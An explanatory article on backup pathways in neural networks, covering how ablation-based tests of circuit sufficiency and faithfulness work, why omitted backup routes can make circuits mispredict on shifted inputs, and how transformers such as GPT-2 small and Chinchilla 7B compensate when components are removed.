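# Backup mechanisms in neural networks and the reliability of sufficient circuits under distribution shift

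## Circuits, ablation and what "sufficient" means

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers propose as the cause of one behaviour. They usually test it by switching off the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still produces the behaviour. If it does, the circuit is sufficient, at least on the inputs they tried. A sufficient circuit can still leave out other routes through the network that lead to the same answer. Some of those routes are backups, which contribute little while the main route works but produce the behaviour when it fails. On inputs unlike those tested, an omitted route might take over or interfere, and the circuit would then predict the network's behaviour poorly.

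Research on circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Most work on backups concerns transformer language models.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. From there on, each token position carries a running total, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream as a sum. After layer ℓ it equals

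h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h₀ is the starting vector, and Attn and MLP stand for what the two kinds of component in each layer add. (The sum leaves out layer normalisation, a step that rescales the stream before a component reads it.) Each component computes its addition from the stream as it stands at that point. So if something early in the sum changes, the later terms can change too.

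The Attn terms come from attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted sum of their transformed contents to the stream. A head "attends" to the positions with high weights. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the stream's contents at each position separately.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes that token. Circuit research often measures a logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of one particular wrong answer. A difference of zero means the model gives both answers the same probability, and a negative difference means it gives the wrong one a higher probability.

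### The IOI task and its circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit that later work keeps returning to. It explains how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each and is tiny by current standards. The researchers generated 100,000 IOI sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of them, and the difference between the two logits averaged 3.56 across all the sentences. For a single sentence, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

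Wang and colleagues treated the model as a graph to describe how it does this. The nodes are components, such as attention heads, and the edges carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a subgraph, meaning some of the nodes and the edges among them. Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, each at particular token positions.

The main route runs through three groups of heads. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", where they attend back to the first "John" and write a signal into the residual stream that this name has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) act at the end of the sentence, where they use that signal to steer the name mover heads away from both Johns. The name mover heads attend to the names in the sentence and copy the one with the most attention into the output, which is Mary because John has been suppressed.

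The 26 heads also include four other kinds. These include heads that detect the repetition by a second method, heads that push against the right answer, and backup name mover heads, which do the copying when researchers switch off the regular name movers. The experiments left every MLP running, so the circuit describes only the attention heads. The model still needs MLPs for the task, which it could no longer do when Wang and colleagues switched off every MLP after the first layer.

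Switching off the heads outside the circuit reduced the average logit difference by 0.46, leaving 87% of the full model's 3.56. That 87% is probably the best-known number in circuit research, and it depends on how the heads are switched off.

### Three ways to switch a part off

Ablation replaces a component's output with another value to see what changes. When the component is a head, some value has to take the place of its output because later components still read the stream. For example, we could ablate one name mover head at the end of the Mary and John sentence.

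Zero ablation, the simplest choice, replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. The choice of zero is rather arbitrary. If a large part of the head's output is the same on every sentence, later components may depend on it, and zeroing the head removes that constant part as well as the part that varies. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. For the IOI circuit, the reference set used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average over many such prompts no longer carries any particular name, but it keeps what all the prompts share, such as the information that a name should come next.

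Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt. Researchers run the model on the Gary, Nora and Naomi sentence, record the head's output, and insert it into the run on the Mary and John sentence. Researchers who study circuits also call this activation patching. The choice of the other prompt determines what the ablation removes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds the parts that store the language. Patching doesn't detect components that treat both prompts alike.

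### Sufficiency and faithfulness

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers ablate everything outside it, run the model on a set of prompts and compare the output with the intact model's. Ablating only the circuit tests whether it is necessary instead. Researchers choose the inputs, the ablation method and the metric, and a claim that a circuit is sufficient means little unless they state all three.

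The score that comes out is faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(M) − m(empty))

Here m is the metric, usually a logit difference, and M is the full model. C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty model, and 1 means it matches the full model on the metric.

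For the IOI circuit, m(M) is 3.56 and m(C) is 3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10. Suppose the empty circuit has no preference between the names, so m(empty) is 0. Faithfulness is then 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87, the same as Wang and colleagues got by comparing the two logit differences directly. Now suppose that the ablated model still leans towards the right name, with a logit difference of 1.00. The same circuit scores (3.10 − 1.00) / (3.56 − 1.00) = 2.10 / 2.56 = 0.82, because the formula gives it no credit for what the ablation left standing. (Both baselines are hypothetical.)

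The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as Rai, Geva and Yao point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). It goes above 1 when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen if the circuit omits heads that work against that answer. For someone who wants a circuit that behaves like the model, a score of 1.3 is no better than 0.7.

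In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found evidence that the three choices matter quite a lot. They tested the published IOI circuit with mean and resample ablation, ablating either whole heads or connections, at either every token position or selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best fits the original hypothesis, with connections ablated at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

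A toy model in the same paper shows why this is more than noise. The model is a small transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections matters only because it carries each token's position. Zero ablation removes that information, so a sufficient circuit has to include the connection. Resample ablation substitutes the value from another prompt, where the positions are identical, so the circuit can omit the connection. Both results are correct, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the ablation and the metric are also specified.

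A circuit's score depends on the inputs even within a single task. In the same tests, the IOI circuit scored higher when the sentence opened with the repeated name than when it opened with the other name. Scores also varied widely between individual prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50% and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can match the model on average partly because it overshoots on some sentences and undershoots on others.

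The logit difference compares only two tokens. A circuit could preserve the gap between "Mary" and "John" while making a third word the most likely output, and its faithfulness would still be 1. Metrics that compare the whole output distribution would detect this.

### New inputs are different from ablations

Anyone who relies on a circuit will eventually rely on it for inputs that were not in the test. Distribution shift is the difference between the inputs on which researchers found a circuit and those on which someone relies on it. The difference can be small. Rai and colleagues gave models lists of objects in boxes and asked what a certain box contained. In one model, the circuit they found using questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

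Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design a shifted input. The circuit's main route depends on detecting the repeated name, so they wrote passages in which both names repeat, adding a sentence about Mary ("Mary had a good day") between the trip to the store and John's gift. The logit difference of GPT-2 small fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the error rate 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. These figures are for the intact model. Wang and colleagues left the question of whether the circuit alone makes the same mistakes for later work.

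Those errors occurred without any ablation. On a new input, every component runs, and the model computes every value in the residual stream from that input. In an ablation, the input sentence stays the same and the experimenter overwrites a value inside the model.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of overwriting a component's output. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried. "Spoofing" is the insertion of false information, which may contradict what the other components carry and push the model into internal states that no training input ever produced. To see how much of the damage comes from spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that hurts the model least. For the median component on the IOI task, this value did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation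 and 11% as much as zero ablation. They attribute the rest of each method's damage to spoofing.

Tests of sufficiency ablate most of the model at once, so they have the same problem. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it context distortion. The circuit's parts stay in place but compute from altered inputs. They compared pairs of equally large circuits from four automatic discovery methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the more faithful circuit agreed less often with the full model's answers on held-out prompts. They then picked 100 persistent cases and restored some of the intact model's signals, which reversed the ranking in 96.

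A part of the model that becomes active after an ablation is responding to a state that the experimenter created. The ablation can't show whether any ordinary sentence would produce a similar state. Conversely, Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results don't show how a model behaves on prompts that weren't tested.

### What people want circuits for

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list the field's goals, including predicting how a model will behave in untested situations and changing what it does, for example by removing hazardous knowledge. A circuit with missing parts puts both goals at risk.

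A circuit becomes less reliable for prediction if a route it omits matters more on the new inputs than on the old ones. The computation it describes then no longer determines the answer, or only partly determines it. This risk comes from distribution shift, and ablation provides only indirect evidence about it.

Changes to the model are more closely linked to ablation, since disabling a component to remove a behaviour is itself an ablation. If someone disables the name mover heads to stop GPT-2 small from completing the IOI task, the model mostly still can, because other heads compensate. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that even a causally validated mechanism doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour, and they give this kind of compensation as one reason.

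## How a pathway outside the circuit can change behaviour on new inputs

Suppose a circuit is sufficient on a set of inputs, D, and someone uses it to predict how the model will behave on a different set, D′. The argument that the prediction may fail goes like this:

1. On D, the circuit alone behaves like the full model.
2. The model has another pathway outside the circuit. On D, this pathway either contributes nothing or favours the same answer as the circuit.
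3. The circuit and the other pathway read different features of the input.
4. These features always go together on D, but they come apart on D′.
5. So the circuit mispredicts the model on D′.

Two functions can agree on every input in D and disagree on every input outside it, so a perfect score on D guarantees nothing about D′. A perfect score also doesn't rule out a second pathway, because the sufficiency test ablates everything outside the circuit, and ablating a pathway that contributes nothing on D doesn't change the output on D.

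Whether a pathway outside the circuit changes behaviour on new inputs depends on the particular model and those inputs. Researchers can measure whether a circuit is sufficient, but they also have to find the other pathway and work out which features it responds to, and a faithfulness score doesn't show either. Anyone who knew which features the circuit and the other pathway respond to could check whether those features still occur together in the new inputs without examining the model.

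The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, which is that the other pathway contributes enough on D′ to change the output and nothing else cancels its contribution. Otherwise, the features could differ on D′ without changing the answer.

Whether a pathway appears to contribute nothing depends on the ablation. Under mean or resample ablation, a pathway that writes a large value appears to contribute nothing if that value is the same throughout D. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found 12 neurons like this in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, using multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting the neurons to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied. A circuit tested with mean ablation could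 therefore omit all 12 and score almost as well, and its score would not show whether their values change on other kinds of questions.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who did much of the early work on circuits, wrote in a forum comment that explanations which "hold narrowly but break off distribution" are among his biggest worries for interpretability, much more so than explanations that apply everywhere but are incomplete. In Anthropic's early days, he studied how language models do arithmetic by testing them only on arithmetic expressions. He quickly found interesting patterns, but his account failed on the full range of training text, where the same components were often mainly doing other things. Olah called the investigation very casual, and it concerned components with several jobs, which is a different problem from backups. In a separate reply in the same discussion, however,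 he also warned that circuits missed on a narrow set of inputs may become active on a broader one, as argued above.

### A toy model with two features

A made-up example is a model that uses two features to score how likely a sentence is to be a question. Feature a is 1 if the sentence begins with a question word, such as "where" or "what", and feature b is 1 if it ends with a question mark. Each feature is 0 otherwise. The primary pathway adds 3a to the score, and the backup adds 3b(1 − a). The factor (1 − a) is a gate that turns off the backup whenever the sentence begins with a question word.

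Suppose D contains only ordinary questions and statements, so a and b are always equal. Someone studies the model on D and proposes the circuit "3a".

| Sentence | a | b | In D? | Primary, 3a | Backup, 3b(1 − a) | Model's score | Circuit's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The station is closed." | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Where is the station?" | 1 | 1 | Yes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
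| "What a lovely day." | 1 | 0 | No | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| "You're leaving tomorrow?" | 0 | 1 | No | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The circuit's faithfulness on D is exactly 1, and further testing on D would not lower it. The circuit predicts 0 on "You're leaving tomorrow?", but the model gives 3.

"What a lovely day." also has one feature without the other. The model wrongly treats it as a question, but the circuit predicts the model's score correctly because the gate keeps the backup off. A test set therefore needs new inputs that activate the backup. If we tested this circuit only on statements that begin with question words, we would find no errors.

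The toy model can also show why an ablation and a new input may give different results. The gate could read feature a directly from the sentence, or it could read the primary pathway's output and close when that output is 3. The two versions behave identically on intact runs for all four sentences, but they differ when the primary pathway is zero-ablated on "Where is the station?". If the gate reads the sentence, it stays closed, the score drops to 0, and the backup remains hidden. If the gate reads the primary pathway's output, it opens, the backup adds 3, and the score doesn't change.

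An ablation on D would therefore reveal the backup in only one of the two versions, though the circuit fails on "You're leaving tomorrow?" in both. The ablation could also reveal a backup that no actual input triggers, if nobody ever gave the model a question without a question word.

### When the pathways favour different answers

In the toy model, both pathways push the score the same way. A backup could also push towards a different answer. Take a model completing the Mary and John sentence, and suppose that its primary pathway favours "Mary" by a logit difference of 3. A second pathway would favour "John" by 3 if nothing silenced it. On D a gate silences it completely. Let g be how far the gate is open, from 0 to 1. The model's margin for "Mary" is then

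margin = 3 − 3g

With the gate closed, the margin is 3 and "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John". If a new kind of input leaves the gate half open, the margin falls to 1.5 and "Mary" is only about 4.5 times as probable. With the gate fully open, the margin is 0 and the two names are equally probable. The circuit predicts a margin of 3 in all three cases.

When the gate is half open, the margin halves but the model still ranks the same name higher, so a test that checks only the ranking would not detect the change. If the second pathway were slightly stronger, favouring "John" by 4, a fully open gate would give a margin of −1 and the model would answer "John".

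### What a backup can do

An omitted backup can have four kinds of effect, and they matter to different people.

- It can preserve the right behaviour by another route, as when the toy model recognises "You're leaving tomorrow?" as a question.
- It can preserve an unwanted behaviour after someone removes the primary pathway. A developer might disable the route through which a model recalls dangerous instructions and find that it still produces them.
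- It can give a different answer, as the stronger "John" pathway does when its gate is fully open.
- It can interfere, weakening or distorting the answer without replacing it. The margin that falls from 3 to 1.5 is an example.

When a backup preserves the right behaviour, the model works correctly but the circuit is a faulty explanation of it. For example, the model treats "You're leaving tomorrow?" as a question even though the sentence has no question word. The circuit attributes this behaviour to question words, so it wrongly predicts that the model will fail on the sentence. Someone who relied on the circuit might build a safeguard against a failure that doesn't happen.

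The same arithmetic is much more worrying if the behaviour is one we don't want. Suppose the score of 3 meant that the model would comply with a harmful request. Based on the circuit alone, we would expect the model not to comply with requests that lacked feature a, but it would comply with some of them.

A backup can preserve an unwanted behaviour after an edit without any new inputs, because the edit is itself an ablation. The other three effects occur only if a change in the input activates the backup.

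### Many circuits can be sufficient at once

Methods for finding circuits usually take a dataset and return one circuit for the task. Rai and colleagues point out that these methods implicitly assume that a single mechanism implements the task. If several quite different circuits pass the same test, we can't tell from the test which one the model uses. Statisticians call a model identifiable when the data can single out one set of parameters, and researchers also apply the term to explanations of neural networks.

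In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested identifiability on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each candidate circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits reproduced the full network's answers with zero error. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

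Preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation. The number of explanations also grew with network size, from a median of 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so the problem might be less severe in models that learn a great many tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the narrow final layers alone, but they couldn't enumerate the circuits in the wide layers before them.

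The 85 circuits must overlap heavily because there are only six hidden neurons to choose from, and many of them probably differ only in connections that hardly matter, so they shouldn't be counted as 85 backups. The result shows that the test may not single out one circuit, since dozens can match the network perfectly on the inputs tried.

Language models are too large for this kind of enumeration, but researchers can search them for a second circuit that avoids the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this in GPT-2 with a search that penalises connections already in the first circuit. On the IOI task they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that share only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Each circuit ranked the right name higher in every test sentence when all connections outside it were set to zero.

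Chen and colleagues argue that these aren't backups, because both circuits are present and active when the model runs normally. But their test shows what each circuit can do alone, not what it contributes in the intact model. Even if they are right, that wouldn't weaken the argument for the risk, which only requires the omitted pathway to be silent or to agree with the circuit on D.

Another of their measurements suggests that the two circuits are not independent routes. When they removed one circuit's connections and kept all the others, including more than 90% of the other circuit, the model ranked the right name higher only about 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. If the other circuit were a working alternative, the model should have done better. Either the few connections the circuits share are essential, or the many connections outside both circuits disrupt the answer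 when one circuit is missing.

Some evidence suggests that connections shared between circuits matter a lot. Chen and colleagues kept only the connections that many IOI circuits had in common. These 11 connections alone still gave over 90% accuracy, and three of them reached 86.7%. When those three were excluded from the search, it no longer found a good circuit for the whole task, but it did find good ones for each of the two sentence orders separately ("Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John"). So even within IOI, which connections the model can do without may depend on the kind of sentence.

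Yavuz found a related ambiguity in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The questions needed two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from the first step alone, which usually made the model favour "Simba" over "Scar". Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the questions where overwriting all 12 flipped the preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

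It was more common when the model was less confident in its answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results. These subsets show that a group of neurons can have a large effect on an answer without being the only group that does. They aren't backups for each other, because a backup would have preserved the answer when the other subset changed.

### Different circuits may still do the same thing

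The argument requires two circuits that read different features, but circuits that look different may read the same ones. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with D. They extracted circuits separately for common and rare tokens, using four frequency bands plus a mixed control. Three extractions per condition in each of five Pythia models (a family of open language models) produced 75 circuits.

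The circuits for common and rare tokens appeared to use the same mechanism, although their connections differed. Connections found only in the circuit for one frequency band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal values between runs on common and rare tokens and found them interchangeable. Repeated extractions from the same band gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search method.

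To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six of these models the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. They didn't test for differences between features inside a single component, so pathways could still differ at that level. Even so, the study's results make it hard to infer from a second circuit's wiring that there is a separate pathway, let alone a risky one.

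A circuit can also fail on new inputs even when no backup mechanism is involved, because it omits something those inputs need. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, showed this in BERT, an older language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. They removed half of the model's attention heads and MLPs in 12 ways. All 12 reduced models stayed within 3% of the full model's accuracy on familiar examples. On a harder kind of example, such as whether "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The actor ran", their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%.

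Bhaskar and colleagues found nine attention heads that all 12 reduced models shared. They had looked for rival pathways as a possible explanation, with some models keeping a good one and others a bad one, but did not find them. Several of the nine heads respond to words that appear in both sentences, which is a crude sign that one sentence implies the other. The full model does better because additional heads build on the output of these nine. Removing any of these additional heads that the harder examples need makes the model fall back on word overlap. For someone relying on the reduced model, the result is much the same as with an omitted backup, but the remedy is different because there is no second pathway to find.

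A pathway outside the circuit can worsen the model's behaviour on new inputs as well as improve it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified transformers by compressing or clustering their internal values. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on new kinds of input than on familiar ones. In some cases the original handled the new inputs and the simplified version didn't, while in others the simplified version did better. A circuit that leaves out an interfering pathway would do better than the full model in the same way, although the study didn't test circuits.

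*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) raises the same problem for transcoders, which are simpler stand-ins for parts of a model. Two programs can produce the same sorted list using different algorithms. Likewise, a transcoder could match the original's outputs by a different method.

### Choosing between sufficient circuits by intervention

If several circuits are sufficient, changing values inside the network might let us choose between them. A 2026 series of forum posts tried this on tiny XOR networks like those of Méloux and colleagues. It focused on two subcircuits, numbered 34 and 44, that gave the same answers as one such network on all four possible inputs. Adding noise to the inputs or scaling them up, for example from 1 to 10, didn't clearly separate the two.

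The experimenters then changed the same neuron in the network and the subcircuit and compared their responses. With values in the neuron's normal range, subcircuit 34 followed the network slightly more closely than subcircuit 44 did. With extreme values, most subcircuits passed, probably because the neurons' outputs level off there.

They also changed neurons outside the subcircuits, which shouldn't affect the network's behaviour if a subcircuit is the whole explanation. Normal values had little effect, but extreme values changed the behaviour in a way neither subcircuit could account for. Perhaps no input would ever produce such values, so this may not be evidence of a hidden pathway.

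The fourth post in the series, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, combines the subcircuit's values from a run on one input with the rest of the network's values from a run on another. Several candidate subcircuits scored perfectly both on whether they were enough to produce the answer and on whether the answer needed them.

Two scores did separate the subcircuits, and both concerned the rest of the network. One measured whether the rest of the network could restore the right answer when the subcircuit carried values from the wrong input. The other measured whether disturbing the rest of the network could spoil the answer. Subcircuit 34 scored highest on both. This makes sense if the concern is backups, because a network that can restore the answer without the subcircuit must have another route to it. But subcircuit 34 had several versions with the same neurons and different connections,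 and the scores did not distinguish between them.

One experiment in the series did change only the inputs. The experimenters retrained the network with almost no noise in its training data, so it learned the four exact inputs and its behaviour elsewhere was largely unconstrained. Subcircuits that agreed on those four inputs now behaved very differently on others. One withstood noise better, another coped better with scaled-up inputs, and some outperformed the full network under noise. The argument predicts this pattern of perfect agreement on D and disagreement on D′, but a result from a two-input network is weak evidence of how often the pattern occurs in language models.

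### The case for redundancy

Redundancy can also make a model's behaviour more stable. Biologists distinguish two kinds. *Networked buffering*, a paper on robustness in complex systems, uses "redundancy" only for identical parts that do identical jobs, and "degeneracy" for parts that respond alike under some conditions and differently under others. Identical copies pose little risk to a circuit's predictions because they read the same features and so respond alike on new inputs, whereas a degenerate backup can respond differently from the part it backs up.

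Degeneracy is also useful because parts that work differently are less likely to fail together. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, gives the example of a boat with both sails and oars. If the wind drops, the crew can row. Someone who had watched the boat only on windy days and explained its movement by the sails alone would wrongly expect it to stop in calm weather.

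Something similar may happen in transformers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests that the residual stream lets training build many fairly shallow sub-networks that work in parallel, so the model depends less on any single path. This hypothesis would explain why models still perform so well when experimenters interfere with their layers, but it doesn't show that they perform better on unusual inputs.

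Some evidence on changed inputs comes from smaller networks of a different type. *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics* (2024) compares recurrent networks (which process input step by step) that have one or both of two mechanisms for adjusting to context. The researchers trained all the networks with the same amount of ambiguity in the context. When they increased the ambiguity in testing, consistency fell in every kind of network, but much less in those with both mechanisms.

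None of this makes a circuit that omits the backup more accurate. In the toy model, the backup lets the network recognise a question that the primary pathway would miss, and the circuit is wrong only on that sentence. How common such backups are in real language models has to be determined by experiment, and most of the evidence comes from switching off parts of the model.

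## How much transformers compensate when a part is removed

The most direct way to look for a backup pathway is to remove the primary one and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Researchers have tried this on transformers ranging from GPT-2 small to models with 12 billion parameters, and later parts of the model usually make up for some of the loss. The amount of compensation varies with the model, the component and the token, and only some of it comes from backups. In all of these experiments, researchers changed the model's internals but not the input text, so the results don't show how often a backup becomes active on a new input.

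### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component can help a model predict a token by raising that token's logit itself or by writing information that later components use. Its direct effect is only what it adds to the logit itself, with all other components held fixed. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the final residual stream by a fixed vector for that token. The stream is a sum of everything the components wrote, so the logit is a sum too:

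logit = DE₁ + DE₂ + … + DEₙ + constant

DE₁ is the direct effect of component 1, and so on. So that the effects can be added, researchers hold the scale of the final layer normalisation at its value in the intact run. Only components that write at the final token position have a direct effect on the prediction, because only attention heads move information between positions.

A component's total effect is how much the output changes when researchers ablate it and let later components respond. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect for most of the layers and prompts they tried. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also break later layers that rely on it.

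Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn this gap into a measure for a single attention head:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on that logit. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. After resample ablation from an unrelated text, the head adds about nothing to that token, so ΔDE is −0.5. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means later parts of the model have offset 60% of the drop.

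Ablating the same head could also have other results:

| Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | Nothing compensates |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overshoot: the model does better without the head |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Later components do worse without the head |

Rushing and Nanda call the last case downstream breakage and don't count it as self-repair.

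The measure does not detect some backups. The duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit write at the second "John" rather than at the end of the sentence, so their direct effect on the answer is zero. If other heads fully compensated for their ablation, neither the logit nor the direct effect would change, and the measured self-repair would be 0. Most of the measurements below therefore concern components that write the answer rather than those that prepare information for it.

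### Self-repair without a backup

A self-repair of 0.3 can arise in different ways. For example, two models might each have an early head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit.

In the "backup" model, a later head adds nothing while the early head works, but adds 0.3 after the early head is ablated. The two heads' combined support for the token falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

In the "suppressor" model, a later head suppresses whatever the early head promotes. The early head contributes 0.5 and the later head contributes −0.3, so their combined support is 0.2. When the early head is removed, the later head has nothing to suppress and also contributes 0, so the combined support falls to 0.

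The logit drops by 0.2 in both models, so both have a self-repair of 0.3, but only the backup model has another route to the answer. In the suppressor model, neither head supports the correct token after the ablation. To tell the two apart, we have to compare the later head's direct effect before and after the ablation. A backup head's effect rises from about zero to a positive value, while a suppressor head's effect rises from a negative value to about zero.

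McGrath and colleagues describe extreme versions of both, in which the ablation doesn't change the output at all. Either another part fully replaces the lost one, or a later part had been cancelling the lost one, so the output was already zero before the ablation.

Leaving a backup out of a circuit creates the risk described in the previous section, but leaving out a suppressor is easier to notice. A circuit with only the early head would predict 0.5 where the suppressor model gives 0.2, and an ordinary faithfulness test on the original inputs should detect that difference.

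### Backup name mover heads

The best-known backups are in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues noticed that the circuit had several copies of each kind of head. To check that they hadn't missed any, they ablated all three name mover heads at once. The model's logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer.

With the name movers still switched off, they repeated the search that had originally found them. For each head, the search replaces its output with the output from a sentence with other names, but only along the routes to the logits that don't pass through another attention head. This time it turned up new heads with a large effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues took the eight with the largest effect and labelled them backup name mover heads. (The search method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) builds on the same idea of removing a primary circuit and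 looking for components that become important.)

The eight backup heads behaved in different ways in the intact model. Four behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, which should leave the difference between the two logits roughly unchanged. One attended more to the first "John" and copied it, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses, so it also copied "John". At least two of the backups were therefore promoting the wrong name before the ablation.

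This is good evidence of a backup pathway, because after the ablation these heads do what the name movers had been doing. But the 5% figure overstates their contribution. The circuit also contains two heads that suppress the right answer, and later research found that part of the compensation comes from weaker suppression once the name movers stop promoting a name. The logit difference probably drops only slightly because some heads take over and others suppress less.

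Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the answer. It was about as faithful as the full 26-head circuit, so a researcher who stopped there would have had a sufficient circuit for IOI but could not have learned from its score that the backups existed.

The label "backup" also applies only to the IOI task. Rushing and Nanda report seeing the backup heads move names in more general text without any ablation. These heads have an ordinary function that is mostly unnecessary in IOI sentences.

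### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

GPT-2 small is tiny, and IOI sentences come from a handful of templates. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the same phenomenon in a 7-billion-parameter model from the company's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". They resample-ablated whole layers rather than single heads, one at a time, and recorded how the direct effect of every later layer changed. They used 15 replacements per prompt because individual ones gave noisy results.

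In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute much more to the answer. When they ablated layer 18, for instance, layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

The study measured compensation across all the prompts by adding up the changes in direct effect in every later layer and comparing the total with the direct effect that the ablation had removed. When an attention layer in the middle of the model was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the removed direct effect. Past layer 13, the repair was partial at every layer. Ablating early layers did a lot of damage even though they had almost no direct effect. The last layers had few layers after them that could respond.

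Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance across prompts in how much later layers compensated. This figure doesn't measure the share of the loss that was restored, since it would be 100% even if later layers always restored exactly half of the loss.

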